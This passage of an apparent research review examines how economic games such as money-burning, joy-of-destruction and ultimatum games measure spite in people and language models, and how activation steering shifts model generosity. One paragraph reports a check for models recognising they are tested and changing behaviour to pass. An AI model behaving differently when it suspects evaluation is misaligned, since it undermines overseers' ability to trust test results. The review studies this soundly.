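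Anger at a procedure can lead people to harm someone who had nothing to do with it. In an experiment by Grosch and Rau that Jeon and Mago review, some participants worked but earned nothing because a discriminatory rule ignored their performance. They destroyed more of their co-workers' money than participants who missed out under fairer rules. Almost all of those under the discriminatory rule destroyed a lot, whether or not they were averse to inequality.

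*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports a clear case of burning that expresses a judgement about what someone deserves. One group of people counted small pictures in grids, and some of them could look up a language model's answers. A second group of 491 people in the UK then received 40 tokens each, which they could spend to destroy part of a counter's 100-token bonus. Each token spent destroyed 5, so the price of harm was 0.2, as in the example above.

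Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus on average when the counter had no access to the model. When they knew the counter had used it, they destroyed more for each additional task it was used on, from 14% for one task to 36% for all five. All the counters in these comparisons had perfect scores and the same bonus, so envy of their earnings can't explain the rise. Including fixed fees, participants also had more money than the counters, £2.65 against £2.00. Participants destroyed more when they rated the counter as lazier, although Niszczota and Grützner warn that people may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just done.

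A participant with a fixed w would have treated every counter alike. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* lists a 1998 model by Levine in which a player's altruism depends on how altruistic the other player is. Here, w seems to depend on how hard the other person worked. A test for vindictiveness should therefore measure the difference between w toward someone who has done wrong and w toward someone who hasn't.

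The median participant destroyed 20% of the bonus of a counter who had used the model on every task. If each token spent destroys 5, however, a player with a constant w should destroy the whole bonus when w is below −0.2 and nothing otherwise. Many participants seem to have chosen a penalty they considered proportionate, so a fitted w would describe their choices poorly.

### Open and hidden destruction

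Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game to remove the usual reasons for harm. Forty Dutch students evaluated magazine advertisements in anonymous pairs that stayed the same for the whole session. Each student received a random number of advertisements per round, from one to three, so partners had equal expected earnings. After each round, each partner could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money, at no cost or gain to themselves.

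In the open version, students could see exactly what their partner had destroyed. They destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, mostly in the early rounds. In the hidden version, the experiment also destroyed a random amount, so a victim usually couldn't tell who was responsible. Students then destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions, with no decline over time. Those with lower earnings didn't destroy more, which counts against envy as the motive.

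Abbink and Sadrieh interpret the hidden rate as evidence of pleasure in being nasty, but they acknowledge that students may instead have wanted to be ahead of their partner, or may have expected harm and retaliated in advance. Callousness is a third possibility, because destroying the money cost nothing. A callous student had no reason to leave the money alone in the hidden version, and one who chose at random among the nine possible amounts, from 0 to 80 cents, would have destroyed something eight times out of nine. In the open version, the same student had a selfish reason to hold back, since the partner could retaliate in the next round. Callous students could therefore have produced much of the difference between the two versions without any spite.

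*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) describes a later version by Abbink and Herrmann that is harder to explain this way. The two players started with the same amount, played only once, could not retaliate and had to pay to do harm. Jeon and Mago give the price as 0.2. In the open treatment, 10% of participants destroyed money, compared with 25.8% in the hidden treatment, where the other player might have lost the money anyway.

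A fixed w predicts a fall instead of this rise. Suppose the other player has a 40% chance of losing the 50 anyway. Paying 10 then destroys only 30 on average, so the price of harm rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and fewer spiteful players should pay it. More people paid, which suggests that many wanted to do harm but held back when the harm would clearly be their doing.

Other experiments mostly support this explanation. In a study of more than 10,000 people by Bauer and colleagues, destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups, where no one could trace the choice to an individual. Vorlaufer's results from 480 people in rural Namibia fit it only partly. Destruction was lowest, at 15.8%, when participants had to tell the experimenter what they had chosen. But it was higher when they were anonymous only to each other (29.8%) than when they were also anonymous to the experimenter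 (19.4%). If concealment were all that mattered, the fully anonymous group should have destroyed the most.

Destruction also depends on the game's wording. Jeon and Mago report that it fell almost to zero when Müller and colleagues described the money as common property. Giving participants something else to do also reduced it, so boredom may account for some of the harm in these games. A destruction rate from a joy-of-destruction game therefore applies only to the description and degree of secrecy used, and a researcher comparing a language model with people needs to match both.

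### Fear and one-sided games

Equal endowments don't remove fear. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden treatment, 25.8% of participants destroyed money, and 56.3% of those who did expected the other player to do the same. In the open treatment, 10% destroyed money, and 85.7% of them expected the other player to do so too. So roughly 11% of participants in the hidden treatment and 1.4% in the open one destroyed money without expecting to lose any themselves.

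This count could be wrong in either direction. Spiteful people may expect others to be spiteful too, so some of those who expected harm may have destroyed money anyway. Others may have expected harm but denied it. A purely selfish player also wouldn't destroy money out of fear, because when both players choose at the same time, destroying the other's money doesn't protect their own. What looks like fear in this game is closer to revenge for harm the player expects.

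Scarcity may make such people more common. Prediger and colleagues had Namibian herders play a joy-of-destruction game, in which players could pay to destroy a partner's money. Of the herders from poor grazing land, 40% did so, compared with 23.3% of those from better land. Among herders who didn't expect their partner to destroy anything, the figures were 22% and 7%.

In first-strike games, harming the other player offers protection. Abbink and de Haan let players build up earnings over several rounds with the same partner. At any point, a player could pay to "deactivate" the partner, which destroyed the partner's earnings and made retaliation impossible. Suppose a strike costs 10 and an opponent who isn't stopped will destroy 50 with probability q. A selfish player expects to lose 50q by waiting, so it strikes whenever q is above 0.2. A strike in this game could therefore come from pure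 self-interest and a pessimistic view of the opponent.

The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could strike and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler one-round game, where about half the participants struck if the opponent could strike too, and 4% if the opponent couldn't. Most of those who struck in the two-sided game chose a defence instead when the experimenters offered one. They had struck to protect themselves, because the game gave them no other way to do it.

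One-sided games are therefore the best available measure of human spite, but their results vary. Besides the zero and 4% from first-strike games, Jeon and Mago report 11% in a 2026 experiment they ran with Chowdhury and 15.5% in a 2012 experiment by Kessler and colleagues. Price may explain part of this range. Abbink and de Haan's players had to pay to do harm, while harm was free in the 2026 experiment, so its 11% could include callous people. The amount of damage may also matter, because a strike in Abbink and de Haan's game wiped out everything the partner had built up, and someone who would take a little from a stranger might hesitate to take it all.

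### Punishment and rejected offers

Many experiments in which people pay to harm someone involve punishment. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares equally. Suppose four players hold 20 each, three contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and the pot doubles. Each player receives 30 from the pot, so the contributors finish with 30 and the free-rider with 50. If a contributor now pays to reduce the free-rider's payoff, the reason might be envy of the extra 20, an attempt to make the free-rider contribute next time, a wish to uphold a norm, or vindictiveness. Playing only once rules out the attempt to change later contributions, but the other three reasons remain possible.

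Free-riders sometimes punish the people who contributed, which economists call antisocial punishment. Envy can't explain this, because the target is poorer than the punisher. Deterrence is an unlikely motive too, since free-riders benefit when others contribute. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published the best-known evidence in 2008, from 16 groups around the world. Some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones, while others punished only low contributors.

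Antisocial punishment varies between societies, so it is unlikely to measure a fixed human taste for harm. Some of it may be revenge by free-riders against contributors they think punished them earlier. Jeon and Mago also cite research that treats it as a way to gain status. Antisocial punishment is closer to spite than punishment of free-riders is, but a researcher would still need a single round and anonymous players to rule out revenge and status-seeking.

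The ultimatum game has the same ambiguity in a simpler form. One player proposes how to divide 100, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 20 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, so the price of harm is 0.25. A responder with w below −0.25 rejects the offer. An envious responder with α above 1/3 also rejects it, because accepting is worth 20 − 60α, which is then negative. A responder who wants to punish the proposer for being greedy may reject it too, without being spiteful or envious in general.

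Two changes to the ultimatum game would help. If a lottery chooses the division and the responder knows it, nobody has been greedy, so envy and spite are the only remaining motives for rejection. If the offer is 50, the responder has nothing to envy or resent, but rejecting it costs 50 to destroy 50. Only a player with w below −1 would do that, which means valuing a stranger's loss more than an equal gain of its own. Unlike the ultimatum game, a burning game can combine a fair division with a low price of harm.

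### The Social Value Orientation slider

Psychologists often measure w with a questionnaire instead of a game. Social Value Orientation is, in the description of Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, a measure of how much weight people give to others' welfare in relation to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced the most common version, the slider, in 2011. It has six main items, each with nine ways of allocating money between the player and a passive stranger. The score is an angle:

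angle = arctan[(average payoff to the other − 50) / (average payoff to self − 50)]

Higher angles mean more concern for the other person. Since the stranger can't respond, fear plays no part.

Only two of the six items can reveal spite. In one, the player always keeps 85 and chooses how much the stranger gets, from 85 down to 15, so harming the stranger costs the player nothing. In the second, the options run from 100 for the player and 50 for the stranger down to 85 and 15. Choosing the low end costs the player 15 and the stranger 35, a price of 0.43 per unit of harm. The player is ahead at every option, so envy is no reason to choose the low end, although a competitive player would like the larger lead. In the other four items, taking money from the stranger increases the player's own payoff, so a selfish player does it as readily as a spiteful one.

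The angle combines all six items and can hide spite as a result. A player with w = −0.3 takes everything possible from the stranger in the free item but refuses to pay 0.43 in the costly one. Over the six items it keeps 92.5 on average and leaves the stranger 44.2, which gives

arctan(−5.8 / 42.5) = −7.8°

A callous player makes the same choices on five items and has no preference on the free one. If it chooses the low end there, it also scores −7.8°, and if it chooses the high end, it scores +7.8°. Every player with w below −0.43 scores −16.3°, however spiteful it is. Murphy and colleagues classify players below about −12° as competitive, so the classification detects only strong spite. A researcher looking for spite would learn more from the two relevant items than from the angle.

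The free item may also be the one that a language model's response biases distort most. Saponara and colleagues found that models' scores on the slider changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. If a callous model tends to choose the first option, it will look generous or spiteful depending on how the options are ordered.

### Why one estimate finds far more spite

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo pooled many destruction experiments in a 2025 meta-analysis. According to Jeon and Mago, it found that people destroyed money about 30% of the time when they could, and that the amount destroyed was 20% of the maximum. These averages are much higher than the one-sided rates of zero to 15.5%, as expected if many of the pooled experiments left room for envy, fear or secrecy.

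The estimate from Stanley and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the one-sided games, because the other player couldn't affect the outcome of a round in their experiment either. They had 73 students choose between two allocations, each giving 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 to another student. They then fitted a utility function to each student's choices and found that 33.33% put a negative weight on the other's payoff. (No whole number of students out of 73 gives that percentage, though 24 out of 72 does.) The researchers conclude that antisocial preferences are more common than earlier work suggested, and that earlier models couldn't capture them because those models lacked the necessary parameters.

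A missing parameter can't explain the low rates in one-sided games, though, because those rates are counts of people who chose to destroy money and don't depend on a model. The gap more likely comes from differences in what the two kinds of experiment measure.

The most obvious difference is the threshold, because a weight of −0.05 counts as negative but a player needs a weight below −0.2 to burn at the usual price. The students' weights averaged only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so a fair number were probably close to zero, where a small error changes the sign. When Stanley and colleagues checked their method on simulated data, it slightly underestimated this weight, by 0.18 standard deviations. That is about 0.05, as large as the average, so some of the negative weights may belong to people who are indifferent or mildly kind.

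A negative weight in their model also doesn't mean that someone will do harm overall, because guilt about being ahead has a separate term. Take a player who values its own payoff at 1 and the other's at −0.3, and whose guilt is 0.26, the average in the sample. Leaving aside the curvature that the full model includes, burning from equal endowments changes its utility by

−10 + (0.3 × 50) − (0.26 × 40) = −5.4

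This player counts as antisocial in the 2025 estimate but would leave the stranger's money alone in a joy-of-destruction game.

Students could also sometimes harm the other person without reducing their own payoff. Of the 625 possible combinations of payoffs, 100 give the chooser the same amount either way but change the other's payoff. Each student made about 60 choices, so roughly ten would have been of this kind. These choices are useful for detecting weak preferences, but a callous student could answer them at random and get a negative weight by chance.

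The students also had only eight seconds for each choice, and some may have responded carelessly. About 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as masochism or self-sacrifice, but inattention would sometimes produce the same result.

The students also knew they could meet the same partners again. Stanley and colleagues accept that some apparent spite may have been punishment intended to influence later rounds, but note that expecting to meet again may also have made people more cooperative. The experiment can't separate these two opposing effects.

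A third may still be right as an estimate of how many people have at least a faint preference for a stranger to do worse, but it is a poor estimate of how many would pay to make that happen. Giving the same people both tasks, with several prices in the burning game, would show how many of those with negative weights are willing to pay anything.

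## What a cost means when the player is a language model

A person who pays $10 to burn a stranger's money leaves the laboratory $10 poorer. A language model isn't paid and has nothing to spend money on. If giving up 10 imaginary dollars is no real loss to the model, a burning game can't distinguish spite from callousness.

One more term in the earlier utility formula makes the objection precise. Let m be the value a player places on a unit of its own payoff and n the value it places on a unit of the other player's:

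utility = m × own payoff + n × other's payoff

The weight w is the ratio n/m. For people paid in cash, we can safely assume that m is above zero. The objection is that m may be zero for a language model, in which case w is undefined and even the slightest ill will would make the model burn at any price.

Suppose two players can each pay to destroy 50 of an opponent's money, with the same noise level as before, τ = 5. One is spiteful and values its own money (m = 1, n = −0.3). The other doesn't value its own money and only slightly dislikes its opponent (m = 0, n = −0.1). At a cost of 10, both burn 73% of the time. The spiteful player burns 93% of the time at a cost of 2 and 27% at a cost of 20, while the other player burns 73% of the time at every cost. We therefore can't answer the objection by measuring the burning rate at one cost, but we might by measuring it at several.

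### What people do with imaginary money

Economists also run experiments in which people only imagine the money. Masclet and Rebière (2023), in *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, compared real and imagined money in a modified dictator game, a giving game and a money-burning game. The effects differed in size, but under both conditions people responded in the same direction to the price and to how the money was distributed at the start. They suggest treating hypothetical incentives as a diluted version of real ones.

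Imaginary money can dilute the effect that a steering experiment measures. Suppose a higher price cuts burning from 40% to 20% with real money and from 50% to 40% with imaginary money. Burning falls in both cases, but by half as much with imaginary money. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, separates the effect of hypothetical stakes on outcomes from their effect on treatment effects. The second matters here because steering is a treatment. Masclet and Rebière's result gives some reason to trust the sign of a steering effect measured with imaginary money, but not its size.

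Some people in hypothetical experiments may not realise that the money is imaginary. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) found that unpaid choices clustered more tightly around the equal split than paid ones in an online dictator game with 1,195 people. It also reports a separate study of 299 people, in which many who read standard hypothetical instructions still expected to be paid. Only an explicit statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" cleared up the confusion. If Masclet and Rebière's participants made the same mistake, the similarity between their two conditions is less informative than it seems.

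People playing for imaginary money can draw on a lifetime of spending real money, whereas a model has only read about it. The human evidence shows that unpaid choices can be informative, but researchers have to check whether this holds for each model they test.

### Whether models respond to the price

In economics, revealed preference theory infers what an agent values from its choices, provided they are consistent enough. A model that burns the other player's points at a cost of 2, does so only sometimes at 10 and stops at 20 is trading its own points against the other player's, even if the points are worth no money. This holds even if burning falls only gradually as the cost rises. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, found that the price elasticity of burning was mostly below one, so a 10% rise in price usually reduced burning by less than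 10%, even among people spending real money.

No published study appears to have tested language models in a money-burning game at several prices. The closest test, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), uses punishment. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer held 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 4,068 simulated participants with 1,017 people.

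All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the cost rose. The models' punishment jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high, and it generally depended less on cost than people's did. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the cost rose, so points can't have worked as a cost for that model. The reasoning models were closer to people, though still less sensitive to cost.

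Envy explains the jump poorly. The divider always had more than the observer, but moving from 15:15 to 16:14 increases that lead by only one point. A rule that any unequal split deserves punishment fits better, and Liu and colleagues interpret the models as strict enforcers of fairness. A player following such a rule may give up 9 points without wanting the divider to suffer.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a similar difference between models in the prisoner's dilemma, trust and ultimatum games. GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. The objection that the money is imaginary is therefore stronger for some models than for others. A researcher should establish that a model responds to price before treating its choice to burn money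 as costly.

A model that responds systematically to price could still be imitating people. It may be predicting what a participant in an experiment would do, and participants respond to prices. In that case the trade-off belongs to the character the model is playing. This matters for deciding whether the model itself wants anything, but matters less for predicting its behaviour, as long as it plays the same character when deployed. Taylor's definition of a preference requires only that the pattern persist across contexts.

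### Costs that get in the way of a task

A researcher can also replace points with something the model demonstrably pursues. Suppose a model has to solve a set of problems and gets ten uses of a calculator. If it solves 80% of the problems with ten uses and 70% with eight, then giving up two uses to damage another player's work lowers its success rate by ten percentage points. This cost can be measured in the model's results and doesn't depend on how the model interprets the word "dollars".

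A budget needed later works in a similar way. The model might receive 100 points and have to make a 95-point purchase in the final round. Spending 10 points on burning would leave it unable to make that purchase. Losing the first 5 points does not affect the model, but losing one more makes it fail, so the budget has to vary across trials to give a usable price.

A cost can also be a task the model likes less. If a model chooses writing a poem over reformatting a table in 90% of free choices, the experiment could require it to reformat the table whenever it chooses to harm someone. The researcher would need to run the free choices first, reversing the order of the options half the time, to make sure the model isn't just picking whichever option comes first.

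All three designs share a weakness. Steering along a malicious direction might make the model care less about solving problems or writing poems. It would then give up more to do harm because the cost had fallen, even if its ill will hadn't changed. In the formula, m falls while n stays the same. Researchers therefore have to repeat the free choices and the unaided task under steering.

Telling the model to maximise its points is simpler but creates a different problem. Burning then disobeys an instruction, so a low burning rate may reflect obedience rather than a lack of spite. Lu and colleagues went further and fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices computed for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. This training makes the model respond to incentives, but it also teaches the model to give no weight to other players' payoffs, and that weight is what a test of spite is meant to measure.

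### How unsteered models divide money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of what unsteered models value. It covers ten open models, including Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4, OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. In its version of the dictator game, the model offers the other player a share p of a pot. The model keeps the rest if the other player accepts and everything if the other player refuses, so a selfish model offers nothing.

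They also ran a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which share to take. A selfish divider should split the pot equally, and the models did so almost exactly. This suggests the models could follow the rules of a simple division game.

In the dictator game, most models offered close to half. Gemma 3 always offered zero, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. Offers often changed with the model's role, but the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it was the player dividing the pot, but recommended offering about 1% when it advised that player.

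Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequality aversion. They use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the convention in the previous section, and report both as logarithms. Converted back, the guilt estimates are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Maverick. The envy estimates are between 1.1 and 3.3. For people, they cite a review that puts both parameters between 0.4 and 0.5. Gemma 3 never varied its offer, so they could not estimate its parameters.

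These numbers need care. With guilt g, an offer p of up to half the pot is worth

(1 − p) − g(1 − 2p)

which rises with p whenever g is above 0.5. A perfectly consistent player with g = 1.5 makes the same offer as one with g = 3.7, namely half. What separates them in the estimates is how tightly their offers cluster. By the fitted model, OLMo 2 (g = 3.7) is about a fifth as likely to offer 40% as 50%, while Phi 4 (g = 1.5) is about half as likely. The higher estimate may therefore reflect a firmer habit of answering "half" more than a stronger feeling about fairness.

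The method also can't detect spite. Its estimates use logarithms, which exist only for positive numbers, so they can't show the negative guilt that a player who enjoys being ahead would have. Gemma 3's offers of zero don't show whether it is spiteful either, because no dictator game can detect spite.

### Personas, disguises and control vectors

In one of three attempts to change the offers, Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional personas, each with an occupation, an age and a short biography. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% in the other models they tested. Those models mostly kept making near-equal offers but changed how they justified them. For example, one model playing an accountant defended an offer of 45% by appealing to professional balance.

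The researchers had more success disguising the game, which they call prompt masking. In one version, the model advises a currency trader who holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to a buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If not, the trader closes the position at full value. The trader's payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, but offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero, and other models' offers also fell.

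Reasoning traces suggest that the disguise works partly by keeping the models from recalling research on dictator games. But the disguise also makes the trader the owner of the position and the buyer an institution, and nobody expects traders to give discounts out of fairness. Cook and colleagues chose their disguises partly to increase social distance, and they don't separate the effect of that distance from the effect of prior knowledge. Disguising a money-burning game in the same way could make it harder for a model to recognize, but could also remove the sense that someone is being harmed.

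Their third method was steering with control vectors. They built the vectors from pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" versus "fair and equitable agent". They then sampled about 100 answers at each steering strength in four models.

In the ordinary dictator game, a positive multiple of the vector moved offers towards zero and a negative multiple moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when steered strongly enough. The vector came from a currency-trading scenario but also changed offers in a game about dividing a pot, so it captures more than the vocabulary of one scenario.

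This is good evidence that steering can change how a model allocates money, but the direction runs from fairness to self-interest, and neither end involves paying to hurt someone. In a test of spite, it would mainly be useful as a comparison, because a model steered towards self-interest should refuse to burn another player's money at any positive price. If steering made it burn more, the model would probably be confused or not value its own points.

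### Retaliation and rejection

In a repeated game, a model can retaliate for an opponent's earlier choices. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other earned nothing. Against an opponent that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine.

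When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. But it started cooperating again when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. Changing the labels, the order of the options and the cover story made little difference.

GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a single defection looks vindictive, but it earned 90 points, and forgiving the opponent would have earned 72. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is also the equilibrium strategy in a game of known length. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the behavior, because GPT-4 always cooperated with an opponent that did the same, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. The opponent's defection may therefore have changed how much weight GPT-4 gave the other player, or GPT-4 may have followed a familiar rule of never trusting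 a defector again. Since retaliating didn't lower GPT-4's score, these games can't show whether it would have retaliated at the expense of its own points.

The study also covers only models released by 2023, namely GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. More recent work finds large differences between models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on scenarios such as an arms race over autonomous weapons. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action best for both sides 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the pattern in its title across 25 models and 38 games. A baseline measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave.

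Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is closer to costly harm, since the responder gives up its own share. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that models' choices varied widely but were predictable from the stakes and from whether the opponent was a person or an AI. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How does AI distribute the pie?*, some models in some settings act like people and reject low offers. Their motives are as hard to identify as human responders' motives. Recent models will evidently forgo imaginary money to deny it to someone else, but no 2026 result appears to establish how the rejection rate changes when rejecting costs more and the offer is fair.

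### Other explanations for a model's choice

A model may recognise the game and answer from memory. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing research on which offers people accept, and Gemma 3 gave as its reason for a tiny offer that the other player would probably take something over nothing. Both reasons fit the ultimatum game, but in the game they were playing, a refusal would have given them the whole pot. Both models had apparently recalled the more famous game, so neither offer is clear evidence of a preference.

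A game's fame may also explain results that look like human emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models before they responded to ultimatum offers. Most then rejected unfair offers more often, as people do, but the study suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. This is less of a concern with burning games, which are less famous. Setting them in new stories would reduce the concern further, as long as the stories kept a victim. For example, a gardener could uproot some of her own seedlings to destroy some of a neighbour's.

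A model can recognise a game without suspecting that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they knew they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. It flagged 0.34% of the samples. That is reassuring for realistic scenarios, although the search misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. A bare game with points also looks much more like an experiment than those scenarios do.

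Wording affects people too. In an experiment described in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), responders turned down low ultimatum offers more often when the option was worded as "reject the proposer's offer" than as "decrease the proposer's payoff", although the consequences were identical. In the punishment game described at the start, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* calls the stage for removing points the "penalty phase", which presents the removal as a sanction. A model might remove fewer points in a "destruction phase", or more in an "adjustment phase". A test should use several wordings and include the variation between them in the uncertainty.

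Some harmful choices will be mistakes. Cook and colleagues also gave their models a job-search problem, in which a worker can keep collecting unemployment benefit or accept a permanent wage. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, and the reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the standard one. A burning game can measure these errors by including choices that serve no motive, such as paying 10 to destroy nothing. If a model pays in 8% of these trials, a burning rate of 8% elsewhere isn't evidence of spite. Steering can raise the error rate, so experimenters have to repeat the check at every steering strength.

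Refusals can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose an unsteered model refuses to play in 40 of 100 trials, burns money in 6 and leaves it alone in 54. It burns money in 6% of all trials but 10% of those it answers. If steering only removes the refusals, and the model still burns money in 10% of the trials it answers, the rate across all trials rises from 6% to 10%. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may refuse mainly in the trials where it would otherwise have burned money. Reporting burning, leaving the money alone and refusing as separate outcomes makes both problems visible.

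### When there is almost no harm to reduce

Ordinary chatbots may burn other players' money so rarely that steering against malice has nothing to change. The guilt estimates suggest this. If both players start with 100, paying 10 to destroy 50 of the other's money changes a player's utility by −10 − 40g, where g is the guilt parameter. That is −70 for a model with g = 1.5 and about −30 for a person with g = 0.5. Tagliabue and colleagues' unsteered models pressed harmful buttons in at most 5% of trials, which is also consistent with this.

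If the unsteered model rarely burns money, a reduction in burning is very hard to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% requires about 80 independent trials in each condition, while a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300. If the unsteered model never burns money, the rate cannot fall, so a null result is not evidence about whether the direction controls harm.

Cook and colleagues' control vector had only slight effects in the currency-trading version of the dictator game, where offers were already near zero. They attribute this to the scenario's strong pull towards self-interest. The same vector moved offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game, where most models offered about half. Steering towards self-interest may have done little in the trading version because offers could hardly fall further, but that doesn't explain why steering towards fairness also did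 little, since offers had plenty of room to rise.

With an open model, a researcher can directly read the probability the model assigns to burning. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is easy to measure this way, but 100 trials would be too few to detect it. Such a fall would show that the direction affects the decision, although it would rarely change what the model does.

Another solution is to raise the baseline. A lower price would do this only if the model is at least slightly spiteful. Giving the other player 200 might work better, because the envy estimates from Cook and colleagues imply that their models would burn a richer player's money. That prediction is based on how rarely the models offered more than half of a pot, and any burning that resulted would come from envy. A prompt asking for a cruel character could also raise the baseline, but steering against malice would then counteract an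 instruction.

Punishment games have the reverse problem. Models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues already punished most unequal splits, so steering could reduce punishment much more than it could increase it. These games are therefore better for testing steering against a vindictive direction. Steering along a malicious direction is easier to test in a burning game with equal endowments, where the unsteered model should not burn any money.

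## Steering generosity and forgiveness in economic games

Researchers who steer language models in economic games have mainly used directions for generosity, forgiveness and cooperation. Their experiments test whether a direction can change what a model does with money as well as what it writes, but they don't measure malice.

### An altruism vector in six games

Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B using a procedure similar to the one Chen and colleagues used for their evil vector. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. The researchers combined each dilemma with five instructions to be altruistic and five to put self-interest first, and steered with the resulting vector at layer 20. The self-interested instructions tell the model to protect its own time and money and to help only when it has something to gain.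 None of them mentions hurting anyone, so the vector contrasts altruism with selfishness rather than spite.

The model then played the dictator game and five other games against an imaginary second player. It proposed splits in an ultimatum game, chose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and fished from a shared lake that collapsed if the two players together took more than 100 fish. In a trust game, it decided how much of $100 to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. In an "Apology Game", it decided how much to compensate the other player for a $100 loss it had caused.

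For each response, Sun and Zhang recorded the trait score, the projection of the average activation onto the vector, and the choice. Before steering, they tested whether prompts changed the scores and projections, and found that altruistic instructions raised both in every game. This is weak support for the predictive claim, because they averaged the activations over a response that already contained the choice and the reasons for it. They also compared responses to different prompts, so the projection may only have reflected which instruction the model received.

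Scores and projections were about the same with self-interested instructions as with no instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that Qwen may be selfish by default in these games, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

Steering towards altruism at a coefficient of 3 produced the rise in dictator gifts described earlier, from $15 to as much as $55. Steering towards altruism also raised offers in the ultimatum game and payments in the Apology Game, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. The reasons the model gave changed too. In the dictator game, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response at a coefficient of 3 and almost never without steering, while "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at −3 and 0.2 times without steering.

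Steering against altruism worked much less well. Choices became slightly more selfish as the coefficient decreased to −2. At more negative coefficients, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again, even though the model's responses discussed utility and payoffs.

Sun and Zhang tested one small model at one layer and report no comparison with random vectors. That comparison is needed because strong steering in either direction raised dictator offers, and a disturbance unrelated to altruism could do the same. Such a disturbance could explain some of the rise to $55, but probably not all of it, because the text also changed in the expected way.

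### When the text and the choice diverge

The Apology Game gave the first sign of a gap between words and choices. As the coefficient went from 0 to 5, the trait score tripled but the payment rose by only half. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the scale. The model could pay at most $100, so a payment that started above $33 could not triple.

The gap was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from answers that favour second chances and answers that favour caution, such as treating past harm as information about someone's character. They tested it in eight scenarios, and in most of them the other player had already behaved badly. Steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness score in all eight. But in the trust scenarios, the costly punishment game and the partner-choice game, the model's choices became less forgiving as the coefficient rose.

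They explain this only for the trust game, where the steered model sent around $30 while writing about rebuilding confidence. Without steering, Qwen tended to write sympathetically about the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

Sending less money may not be unforgiving. Each dollar sent becomes three, so the investment pays off only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives. A player who bears no grudge but expects little back will send a small amount. The partner-choice game has the same problem. One potential partner had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games, and the other in two of ten. A player can prefer the more reliable partner without resenting the other.

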